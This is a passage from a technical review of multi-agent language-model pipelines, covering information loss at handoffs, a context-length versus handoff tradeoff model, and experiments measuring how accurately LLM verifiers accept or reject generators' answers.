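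Tran and Kiela get from information to accuracy by imagining an ideal reader of *C*. This reader could write the messages *M* itself and then apply whatever rule the receiving model uses to turn them into an answer. Its lowest achievable error rate therefore can't be higher than that of a reader who sees only *M*. This step assumes that the ideal reader has unlimited computation. A real model with a fixed compute budget may not be able to reproduce the messages, especially if a different model wrote them.

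In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a more general result. It covers any finite, loop-free network of models in which some models receive outside signals and all may exchange messages and use randomness. A fixed number of review rounds fits this description if each round counts as a new node. For any bounded measure of loss, the network's expected loss is at least that of a central decision maker who sees the same outside signals and uses them optimally. This is because the network's final action can depend on the correct answer only through those signals, so the central decision maker could produce the same action from the signals and some random numbers.

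Ao and colleagues also calculate the loss from a handoff. Suppose the sender has information *H*, the receiver sees only the message *M*, and a logarithmic rule scores the probabilities the system reports. The best achievable score worsens by exactly *I*(*Y*; *H* | *M*), the information about the answer *Y* that *H* contains and *M* leaves out. In the connector example, the loss is the whole bit. Losses add up along a chain of handoffs.

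One experiment tested an extreme case, in which only the first model in a relay saw the question. It used 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own, but a relay of two models scored 41.2%, three scored 43.5%, and five scored 22.5%, slightly below chance. In the three-model version, the first model's prompt told it to analyse the question without answering it. These scores therefore show how much a badly designed handoff can lose, and most real systems would do better. The message format also made a large difference. On a subset of 50 questions, the three-model relay scored 58.1% with prose messages and 75.2% when each message consisted of four probabilities, one per option, though in the latter version the first model had in effect answered the question.

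### What the verifier gets to read

A verifier usually has much more information than the later models in that relay because it reads the whole problem and the whole solution. If it rejects the solution, the generator receives the critique in addition to the problem and its own earlier work. Ao and colleagues prove that giving a decision maker an extra signal never worsens the best achievable result. When a critique leads a generator to abandon a correct answer, as in Huang and colleagues' yogurt problem, the error comes from how the generator used the critique.

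Information is lost again when the system shortens what one model passes to another, as when Tanveer cut long solutions before review. Rethlas loses information by design, because its verifier doesn't see the generator's notes.

The same problem arises in debates. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applies the data processing inequality to copies of one model that argue over several rounds. If each round depends only on the previous round's output, the models' output can't gain information about the original evidence on average. In one debate format, accuracy was 88% of its level without debate, while a score for how well the evidence supported the models' claims fell by 43%. This limit doesn't apply if the models receive the evidence again in every round, which is a reason to show a verifier the original sources as well as the generator's account of them.

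With full access, no information is lost in the handoff, but the limit from the delegation theorem still applies. A critique that the verifier derives from the problem and the solution contains no information about the answer that an ideal reader couldn't work out from the problem alone.

### Information that a model has but can't use

That limit can be far above what any real model achieves. The text of a math problem determines its answer, so an ideal reader would always get it right. In Tim's streaming problem, the verifier found the error using only facts the generator also had.

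*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) addresses this gap with a measure of information that counts only what a reader with limited computation can extract. An encrypted message may contain a complete plan, but a reader who can't break the code can extract almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, so the data processing inequality fails for this measure. *Data Checklist* (2024) reconciles the two views by noting that processing creates no information in the classical sense but can make existing information easier to use. A verifier's critique can likewise make existing information easier for a generator to use.

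In a revision of their paper from October 2026, Ao and colleagues divide a system's risk of a wrong decision into two parts:

risk = *V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*)

*V*(*H*) is the lowest risk achievable with the available information *H*, and *e*(*H*) is the additional risk from using that information badly. A reviewer who checks a proposed plan against known constraints can reduce *e*(*H*), but only new information can reduce *V*(*H*). For a math problem, *V*(*H*) is zero, so every mistake contributes to *e*(*H*), and the theorem doesn't rule out a verifier that eliminates them all.

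Long contexts are a common cause of such mistakes. Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and asked it to look up one entry. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and all 25 with a limit of 32,768. When the model that held the table was told in advance which entry was needed and sent only that entry, the final model answered every question correctly with the 4,096-token limit.

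Tran and Kiela recognize this limitation. If a model can use only a degraded version of its context, the inequality no longer guarantees that the model will do at least as well as a reader of good summaries. In their tests, a multi-agent pipeline outperformed the single model once random words had replaced 70% of the context.

### New evidence

Under the delegation theorem, a verifier can still help if it adds outside information. Ao and colleagues distinguish self-critique that only re-reads existing material from executable tests and external validators. Re-reading can't lower the minimum risk, but a test result can if it reveals something the existing material doesn't.

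Their experiments include a clear case of each kind. On questions about 200 fictional entities, GPT-4.1-mini scored 24.3% without a lookup tool, which is about chance on four options, and 82.7% with one. Checking could not have raised the first score much, because nothing in the model's training or prompt pointed to the answers. On the MMLU questions, the model scored 87.2% with access to Wikipedia, a little below the 90.7% it scored alone. It presumably knew most of the relevant facts already. *PACE* (2026) adds two more cases where several models can escape the bound: sandboxed execution, in which a system runs code in an isolated environment, and tasks that require separate contexts.

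None of this shows that the evidence has to come through a second model. The theorem's central decision maker receives every outside signal, including search and test results. This supports Kamoi and colleagues' objection to experiments that let only the correcting stage search.

Differences in training are harder to remove. If a verifier learned a fact that the generator didn't, that knowledge adds information about the answer, so the theorem treats it as an outside signal. The ideal decision maker would have both models' knowledge, but developers can't easily transfer one model's knowledge to another, so an external verifier may be the practical way to use it. Self-verification lacks this advantage, since a second copy of the generator with the same text can help only by reducing *e*(*H*).

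### When a long context costs more than a handoff

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model the choice between one agent that keeps its whole history and a series of agents that hand over summaries. An agent here is a model carrying out a task in many steps. The task succeeds only if every step does. A single agent's context grows with each step, and its error rate may grow with it. A fresh agent starts with a short context but has only the summary of the earlier steps.

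The model measures each step by its log-loss, −log(1 − *ε*), where *ε* is the chance that the step fails. Log-losses add up over a task because probabilities of success multiply. The attention tax at each step is the single agent's log-loss minus a fresh agent's. The handoff tax is the extra log-loss from using a summary instead of the full record, after adjusting for the difference in context length.

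In Anchan and Sen's running example, an agent reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. Each step has a log-loss of 0.002 plus 0.005 for every 1,000 tokens of context, and each handoff adds another 0.02. They chose these values for illustration.

The single agent's log-loss at step *t* is then 0.007 + 0.002*t*. A fresh agent that takes over for one transaction has a log-loss of 0.0105 for the step and 0.02 for the handoff, or 0.0305 in total. The single agent is the more reliable of the two up to step 11 and the less reliable from step 12. Since it builds up a lead in the early steps, dividing the work pays only for ledgers of at least 22 transactions:

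| Transactions | One agent succeeds | Fresh agent for each transaction succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 5% |

When log-loss rises in a straight line with context, the general condition for dividing the work after every step is

*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*)

where *L* is the number of steps, *h* the handoff tax, *λ* the increase in log-loss per token of context, *s* the length of the summary and *k* the number of tokens that each step adds. In the example the right side is 21.5. A fresh agent for every transaction is also more than the task needs. On a long task the best number of steps per agent is about √(2*h*/(*λk*)), here between four and five.

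If accuracy doesn't depend on context length, the attention tax is zero and a single agent never does worse than several, at any depth. This matches Tran and Kiela's conclusion. Whether accuracy depends on context length can depend on what counts as an error. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b 100 arithmetic problems, twice at each of five context lengths, varied by adding irrelevant prose. The share of wrong numbers was 5.5% with the shortest context and 6.0% with about 63,000 extra tokens. Over the same range, the share of responses that omitted the required answer line rose from 0 to 25.5%. The instruction to include that line was at the start of the prompt, far from the question.

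In this theoretical model, adding a second agent has no benefit in itself. The agents can all be copies of one language model, and a single agent that periodically clears its context and continues from its own notes loses information in the same ways. Any gain from dividing the work this way comes from shorter contexts.

### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on computer-generated ledgers, again with gpt-oss-20b. Some transactions released a hold or reversed a payment from three to twelve steps earlier. The earlier entry was identified only by its number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. The single agent processed the whole ledger in one conversation. In the divided system, each agent processed five transactions and then wrote a handoff note with the balance, the open holds and the amounts of the last twelve transactions.

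Context length mattered far more here than in the arithmetic test. The single agent failed 2.7% of steps with under 2,000 tokens of context and 71% with over 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, the researchers ran the first twelve transactions in each of 100 other ledgers, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. Agents that continued from the full record failed 5.2% of steps, while agents that started from a note failed 2.0% because their context was much shorter. After correcting for context length, the researchers estimated the handoff tax at 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the experiment can't rule out a tax of zero.

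From these measurements the model predicted that the divided system would start to win at a depth of 10 transactions. The researchers compared the systems at depths of 20, 50 and 100, with 100 ledgers at each:

| Transactions | Predicted, one agent | Predicted, divided | Observed, one agent | Observed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 61% | 50% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 27% | 6% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 11% |

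A ledger counted as correct if every transaction changed the balance by the right amount and every note passed the balance on unchanged. Percentage fees didn't count, because an early mistake in the balance makes every later fee wrong. The divided system had the higher success rate at all three depths, within 9 points of the prediction each time. It also got the final balance right more often.

The crossover remains untested. No run was shallow enough for the single agent to be predicted to win, and the crossover's uncertainty range, from 6 to 27, includes the shallowest run. The researchers settled on their analysis method after all the runs were complete, so even though the predictions used no results from the divided system, they are weaker evidence than ones fixed in advance would be.

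Both systems had the same token limit for each step but used different amounts of computation. At depth 20, the divided system generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in its notes. At depth 100, the two generated nearly the same number, but the single agent read ten times as much text because it reread its growing history at every step.

### How a verifier enters the model

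The ledger experiment had no verifier. In the theory, Anchan and Sen add one that checks each fresh agent's step before the next agent builds on it. The verifier would catch a share *q* of errors if its own mistakes had nothing to do with the generator's. With probability *r*, however, whatever misled the generator also misleads the verifier. Its effective recall is then

*q*(1 − *r*)

Suppose a generator fails 10% of steps, *q* is 80%, and the generator gets one retry after each error that the verifier catches. If the retry also fails 10% of the time, the final failure rate is 2.8% when *r* is 0, 6.4% when *r* is 0.5, and 10% when *r* is 1. When *r* is 1, the verifier doesn't reduce failures at all, however good it would be at checking another generator's work. In practice, a retry probably fails more often than a first attempt, because failures tend to occur on hard steps.

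Error recall measured on a generator's own mistakes is already the effective figure, because it includes the effect of any shared blind spots. Multiplying the self-review figure from Tanveer's experiment by 1 − *r*, for example, would count that effect twice. Separating *q* from *r* requires further tests, such as giving the same verifier comparable errors from unrelated generators.

The model assumes that checking never turns a correct step into a wrong one, so it leaves out the damage from false rejections, which mattered greatly in the revision formula. It does account for the tokens that the verifier and the retry use. The fresh agent could have used those tokens for its own work, so verification is worthwhile only if it reduces failures by more than that work would have.

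Anchan and Sen also suggest that if *r* is lower for a verifier with a fresh context than for a model checking itself partway through its reasoning, verification helps more at a handoff, and systems that divide the work benefit more from it. The derivation is sound, but they did not test whether *r* is lower with a fresh context. The experience of QED's developers with separate calls to one model suggests that a fresh context alone may not lower *r* enough. A direct test would run the same verifier prompt in both positions on the same solutions.

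### What the theorems settle for a generator and a verifier

If the two models have the same evidence, no exchange between them can beat the best possible use of that evidence. This limits what a verifier can do on factual questions, because when neither the documents nor the models' training contains the answer, a second model can reject a guess but has no basis for supplying the correct answer. On math problems, the best possible use of the evidence would leave no errors, so the theorems allow both a verifier that corrects every error and one that makes the generator worse.

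Developers also usually have to choose between adding a verifier and giving the same imperfect generator more tokens, which is a different comparison from the one in the theorems. With more tokens, the generator might find its own mistakes by reasoning for longer, or it might sample more answers so that a majority vote overrides them. Either option can reduce *e*(*H*), but the inequalities don't determine which reduces it more for the same amount of compute. That depends on the verifier's effective recall, its false rejection rate and the generator's ability to use criticism, which have to be measured in experiments.

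## Experiments in which the checker selects answers

In the simplest verification experiments, the verifier only selects which of the generator's answers to keep, so it can't make a correct answer wrong.

Acceptance rates vary widely between verifiers in the measurements that *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed. One language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In another test, AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model trained for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. By the odds rule for precision, acceptance by the language model multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 2.5, and acceptance by AceMath multiplies them by about 30. AceMath's test may have been easier, since its wrong answers were artificial corruptions rather than a generator's own mistakes.

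### Thirty-seven models checking one another

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine datasets. They generated three of these: small logic puzzles, Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, and products of 4-by-4 matrices. The others were GSM8K, GPQA, two groups of MMLU subjects, a set of commonsense questions, and 963 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. They prompted the verifier to grade a student's answer and to reason before giving a verdict.

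Most of the results come from 21 models in four families, all of which were trained further after learning to predict text. Two of the families overlap, because the four DeepSeek models are Qwen networks retrained on output from DeepSeek's R1 model.

Verifier gain assumes unlimited resampling, so Lu and colleagues tested whether it predicts how much a real system improves with a limited number of attempts. They took the three smallest models from each family and tried all 144 pairings of generator and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. A developer can therefore compare verifiers using a single round of verdicts, without resampling. However, the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

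On average, verifiers gained most on answers from other model families, less on answers from their own family, and least on their own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems did not gain more from checking themselves. Compared with weaker models, they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers but a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families.

### Why strong models gained little from checking themselves

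Lu and colleagues suggest that a separate self-check added little to the newer reasoning models because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which usually wrote phrases such as "let me check" in their solutions, gained almost nothing from the separate check, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which rarely wrote such phrases, gained more. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment tested whether the separate check helps the newer models more when their own checking is suppressed.

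Comparing Qwen models before and after reasoning training gives more direct evidence that training matters. Training raised average accuracy by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points for Qwen3. When the trained models checked their own answers, they rejected fewer correct ones but accepted more wrong ones, and their verifier gain fell. When they checked answers from other model families, their gain rose, especially for Qwen3.

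Part of this pattern arises because a verifier can add less when the generator is already accurate. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 26 points if the generator is right half the time, but by only about 7 points if it is right 90% of the time. When a strong model checks itself, the generator is strong, while its cross-family average includes many weaker generators.

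This lack of room can't explain why the false acceptance rate rose, since that rate is calculated only from wrong answers. But stronger generators also make mistakes that are harder for any model to detect, so the averages don't show how much of the increase comes from a model favouring its own reasoning.

To separate a verifier's general leniency from a tendency to accept its own errors, an experiment has to compare how the same verifier judges its own errors and other models' errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes such a design for questions about medical images. Every model judges every other model's wrong answers without being told who wrote them, and a regression controls for each verifier's general leniency and for how convincing each generator's errors are. Any remaining tendency to accept its own errors is specific to the verifier.

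Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found little benefit from self-selection even in a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The model wrote 12 solutions to each problem and then scored them. Choosing the top-scored solution was less accurate than taking a majority vote of the same 12 on five of seven benchmarks, and about as accurate on the other two. On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, self-scoring reached 62.2% and the vote 65.4%, although self-scoring used more compute.

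### Similar solutions and shared mistakes

Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting each written solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They compared the embeddings of the two models' solutions to each problem and averaged the results over all problems. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

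A second measure, the probability the verifier assigns to the generator's text, gave the same result across families. Similarity may still partly reflect ability, because two models that both solve a problem tend to write similar solutions. The correlation can help in choosing a verifier, but it doesn't prove that making the solutions less alike would reduce errors.

Another explanation for these shared mistakes is that verifiers accept whatever seems plausible to them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested this by giving a model wrong answers it had not written. The model accepted 31% of plausible wrong answers, 11% of clearly wrong answers on the right topic, and 2% of answers taken from a different question. The paper's statistics imply that it accepted about 60% of its own wrong answers. A model's own mistakes are presumably the ones it finds most plausible, so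 it could accept them at a high rate without recognizing its own writing.

Models from different developers find somewhat different errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. When one review came from the same model and one from a different model, 41.2% of the errors found by either review were found by both, compared with 52.2% for two same-model reviews. Together, one review of each kind found 56.7% of all the planted errors, while two same-model reviews found 42.7%. But the combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, and a review by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than one by the original model. The advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the difference between the models.

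### Mathematics, logic and factual recall

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, verifiers helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles, GSM8K and AIME than on commonsense, science and social-science questions. They attribute the difference to how much work it takes to check an answer. A model has to search for the solution to a Sudoku or logic puzzle, but it can check a completed Sudoku grid just by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and square. It can check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle by substituting the values into each clause.

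Matrix multiplication offers little of this advantage, even though it is mathematics, because a model checking a small product mostly has to calculate it again. Checking a historical claim likewise requires nearly the same knowledge as answering the question. The results for matrix multiplication were closer to those for factual questions.

Self-verification did especially badly on recall because a model that has learned a false fact gets no reason to doubt it from reading its own answer. In a reasoning problem, the text contains steps that the model can repeat. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) draws a similar distinction: a model may notice that a chain of reasoning is fragile but fail to notice that a fluent answer is false.

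Gains were also larger on easier tasks when another model did the checking, but not when a model checked itself. AIME was an exception, with larger gains than expected for its difficulty. Lu and colleagues suspect that some models had seen similar problems in training, which is likely for a public competition with problems dating back to 1983.

### Hard problems and subtle errors

Zhou and colleagues examined problem difficulty and model ability separately. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier, on 12 benchmarks containing 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that require reasoning about short texts. Every generator answered every problem 64 times, and they defined a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all 15 generators. The verifiers then judged eight of each generator's 64 answers to each problem,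 half of them correct where possible.

Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but the share of wrong answers they caught did not vary consistently with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues traced this to verifiers' tendency to solve the problem themselves and reject any answer that differs from their own.

In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two matching balls among his six, so the probability is 1/3. The generator gave this answer. GPT-4o, as the verifier, also counted two favourable balls out of six, but then gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

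When GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard problems, the solution it had worked out for comparison contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. Gupta and Joshi report that the false rejection rate in this work was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A system that filters answers to hard problems may therefore discard about half of the correct ones, which are already rare.

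The generator's ability mainly affected the share of wrong answers that the checker caught. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Because it accepted the other 83%, filtering Qwen3-32B's answers would multiply the odds of a correct answer by only 1.2, even if it accepted every correct one.

Weak generators often make errors that a reader can spot without solving the problem. For example, when asked for the probability that two numbers chosen from the first six primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and got 100%. Stronger generators more often made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and reasoned consistently from there. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to check 98,782 wrong responses for contradictions, basic calculation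 errors and missing answers, and found fewer of these flaws in responses from stronger generators.

Some of the drop in error recall may come from verifiers being more lenient towards stronger generators, which Iyengar corrected by resetting thresholds. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers returned only a verdict, so there was no threshold to reset.

### When a stronger verifier helps

Models that solve more problems are generally better verifiers, but Zhou and colleagues found that the relationship was close only for problems of medium difficulty. On those problems, the correlation between a model's success rate and its balanced accuracy as a verifier exceeded 0.9.

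Extra problem-solving ability helped verification much less on hard problems. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% when verifying. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their verification accuracy differed by about 10 points. Finding a subtle mistake in someone else's solution is apparently a different skill from solving the problem.

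On hard multiple-choice questions, some verifiers did worse than chance. For example, a verifier might always choose a wrong option on a question with three options. If it accepted only answers that matched its own, it would reject every correct answer and accept about half of the wrong ones, because there are two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy would be 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

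Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier made little difference on the easiest and hardest problems, or when the generator was strong. In those cases, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. The main patterns also held for Qwen3-235B and for two reasoning models that wrote much longer checks, although the reasoning models caught more errors on easy problems.

### A small generator with a large verifier

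A verifier can narrow the accuracy gap between weak and strong generators because weak generators' errors are easier to catch. On a set of 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B without a verifier. After GPT-4o filtered 64 answers per problem from each model, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

That figure comes from problems in a favourable range of difficulty, which the average model solved in 70 to 80% of attempts. Across all the problems in a subject, verification closed 30 to 50% of the gap for most pairs of models. The filter also had access to GPT-4o in both cases, so the experiment compares two small generators with the same expensive help and doesn't show that Gemma2-9B plus a verifier is cheaper than a better generator.

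Zhou and colleagues tested that more directly by using GPT-4o either to answer the same 181 problems or to verify answers from Qwen3-4B:

| System | Accuracy | GPT-4o tokens | Qwen3-4B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | none | 551 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 482 | none |
| Qwen3-4B checked by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

The paper describes this as a 2.5-fold reduction in GPT-4o tokens, rounding GPT-4o's solo use to 483 in the text. The table doesn't appear to count all 64 samples, because it lists 551 tokens for Qwen3-4B both with and without the verifier, which is about the length of one solution. If GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens about each of 64 solutions, it would use 12,352 tokens per problem, about 26 times as many as answering once, and Qwen3-4B would use another 35,264. The 193 tokens also can't include the solution GPT-4o had to read, which is longer than that.

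The saving could still be real in a system that checked one answer at a time. Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time, so such a system would usually accept the first answer and stop, and would need only a little more than 193 GPT-4o tokens per problem on average. Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of the filtered pool but did not run such a system.

The answers the verifier chose from Qwen3-4B's were 0.2 points more accurate than GPT-4o's own, a negligible difference on 181 problems. The benefit, if there is one, is a lower price for the same accuracy. Qwen3-4B might also have made up the 1.4-point difference with a single, longer chain of thought, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested verification against that alternative.

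### Trained verifiers on unfamiliar problems

Zhang and colleagues trained reasoning verifiers on GSM8K's school problems and then used them on the harder competition problems in MATH. Using a reasoning verifier to choose among 32 solutions raised the share of problems solved from 28.0% to 44.6%. The reasoning verifier matched the 32-solution result of a scoring verifier with only about five solutions.

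That comparison counts only solutions, which makes the written checks look more efficient than they are. Five solutions with 32 written checks each require 160 checks, while the scoring verifier computes 32 scores without writing anything. The training also supplied information that the generator lacked, because Gemini 1.0 Pro was given a correct solution when it wrote the example checks.

A trained verifier may lose its advantage on less familiar problems. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter step verifier to guide a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They consider MATH familiar to the verifier because the verifier's training data came from MATH problems. The other four benchmarks were OlympiadBench and sets of science, commonsense and logic questions.

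They compared several ways to use the verifier. A weighted vote gives more influence to solutions with higher scores. Beam search instead applies the scores while the generator is writing. It proposes several next steps, keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions and continues from those. The table also includes the researchers' own method, which is explained below. Compute is in trillions of arithmetic operations per MATH problem:

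| Method | Compute | MATH | Olympiad | Science | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 2.1 | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| Vote of 25 | 44.6 | 76.5% | 38.7% | 63.4% | 46.6% | 56.0% |
| Weighted vote of 5 | 52.0 | 78.0% | 38.6% | 61.5% | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| Weighted vote of 25 | 253.1 | 80.5% | 43.6% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 56.2% |
| Beam search on step scores | 338.9 | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
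| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 290.2 | 81.1% | 45.0% | 70.3% | 54.5% | 64.5% |

A plain vote over 25 solutions uses about as much compute as a verifier-weighted vote over 5, because the verifier is much larger than the generator and checking a solution takes nearly five times as much compute as generating one. In that comparison, the weighted vote did better on MATH, equally well on OlympiadBench, and worse on the other three benchmarks. When both methods used 25 solutions, the weighted vote did better on all five benchmarks but used almost six times as much compute.

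Beam search did worse than a single unchecked solution on science, commonsense and logic, despite using about 160 times the compute. Taking a majority vote among its finished solutions, instead of returning the one the verifier scored highest, raised science accuracy from 44.8% to 62.1%, which shows that the search had produced better answers than the verifier chose. In a separate test on OlympiadBench and the science questions, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew beyond a certain point, as one would expect if a wider search finds more steps that the verifier wrongly scores highly.

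Step scores also reward work that is correct but useless, such as restating the problem. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict whether a partial solution would reach the right answer. Their method proposes one next step at a time and accepts it with a probability that depends on both the step score and this prediction. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring the better ones. It writes five complete solutions this way and takes a vote. The randomness keeps the solutions varied, so an error by the verifier is less likely to affect all of them.

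This method had the highest average accuracy, 63.1%, compared with 59.4% for the weighted vote over 25 solutions. But plain voting could have used roughly 160 solutions for the same compute, and the main comparison stops at 25. The researchers also didn't report how well a 7-billion-parameter generator performs alone, so some of the improvement may come from bringing in a larger model.

Liu found a similar loss away from mathematics with larger models. The verifiers chose among 12 solutions by Qwen3-235B:

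| Selector | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 32.3% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 95.6% | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6% | 26.8% |
| At least one solution correct | 98.6% | 53.0% |

Only AceMath beat the vote on MATH-500, by 0.4 points, and no checker beat it on GPQA. A problem with the setup may have affected the GPQA figures, because 33.3% on four-option questions is surprisingly low for Qwen3-235B.

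### Selecting an answer or solving the problem

A capable verifier may choose the right answer simply because it can solve the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this by running each verifier with and without the generator's candidate answers. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about long videos, and Qwen3.5-27B generated eight candidate answers per question. The verifier received frames from the video.

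On Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 questions, at least one candidate was correct 78.8% of the time, but a majority vote scored only 58.9%. Four verifiers tried to recover some of the difference:

| Verifier | Answering alone | Choosing among candidates | Change from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B itself | 27.7% | 59.0% | about 0 |
| Phi-3.5-V | 32.5% | 51.8% | −7.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +3.1 points |
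| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.8 points |

The weaker models improved most when they were shown the candidate answers, but they still did no better than the vote. Phi-3.5-V, a small Microsoft model, improved by 19.3 points and would still have made the system worse. The size of this improvement is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier is worth using.

Even GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage is uncertain. The verifiers sometimes picked an option that was not among the eight candidates' answers, and the scores above give credit for those picks when they are correct. When only the candidates' answers can earn credit, GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement over the vote is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

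On TempCompass, a test of how well models follow events over time, Muse Spark 1.1 was 87.2% accurate as a selector, compared with 79.2% for the vote. It scored about a point higher when it answered without seeing the candidates. On VRBench, where the vote was already 91% accurate, using Muse as a selector lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. These are video questions, and the effects may differ in size for text, but it would make sense there too to have the checker answer without seeing the candidates. Zhou and colleagues' GPT-4o comparison includes this control, and GPT-4o did almost equally well whether or not it saw the candidates.

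Liu's most successful selector was a panel of four models from different families, each of which solved the problem without seeing the candidates. The system then chose the candidate answer that most of the panel had reached. On 30 AIME problems from 2024, this raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%, the highest possible with those 12 candidates. But the panel's own majority answer was right 70.0% of the time, so restricting the panel to selection lowered accuracy by 13 points. The other models had contributed better solutions, though Liu notes that a panel may not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability.

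### Results with newer models

Most of the models in Lu and colleagues' and Zhou and colleagues' experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Evidence from newer systems suggests that the verifier's ability still matters a great deal on difficult questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested three pairs of models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The verifier could challenge the generator over several rounds, so this was not pure selection, but the accuracy of accepted answers can be compared with the accuracy of all answers:

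| Pair | Share of answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 checking Sonnet 4.6 | 31% | 15.2% | 20.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 checking Opus 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro checking GPT-5.5 | 52% | 59.0% | 45.6% |

The answers Haiku accepted as verifier were less accurate than the generator's answers overall. The figures imply that Haiku accepted about 23% of correct answers and 33% of wrong ones. The paper attributes this to weak verifiers challenging answers on subjects they partly know and accepting answers they can't evaluate at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted about 67% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 39% of its wrong ones, for a verifier gain of 13.4 points. The two pairs differ in generator, verifier and family, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these.

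A test on GPQA changed only the verifier, keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro as the generator. Accepted answers were 6.6 points more accurate than the others when the verifier was the small Flash-Lite model, and 17.3 points more accurate when it was GPT-5.5-pro. Exchanges with GPT-5.5-pro also lasted an average of 14.3 rounds, compared with 1.9 for Flash-Lite, so the stronger verifier used far more compute as well as being more capable.

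The difference is similar when models choose among finished attempts. *Blind Spots* (2026) had several models choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at tasks in a computer terminal. On a scale from 0% for choosing at random to 100% for always choosing a successful attempt when there was one, GLM-5.2 scored 53% on one benchmark and 65% on another. Small models scored 28 to 31% on the first and 41 to 45% on the second.

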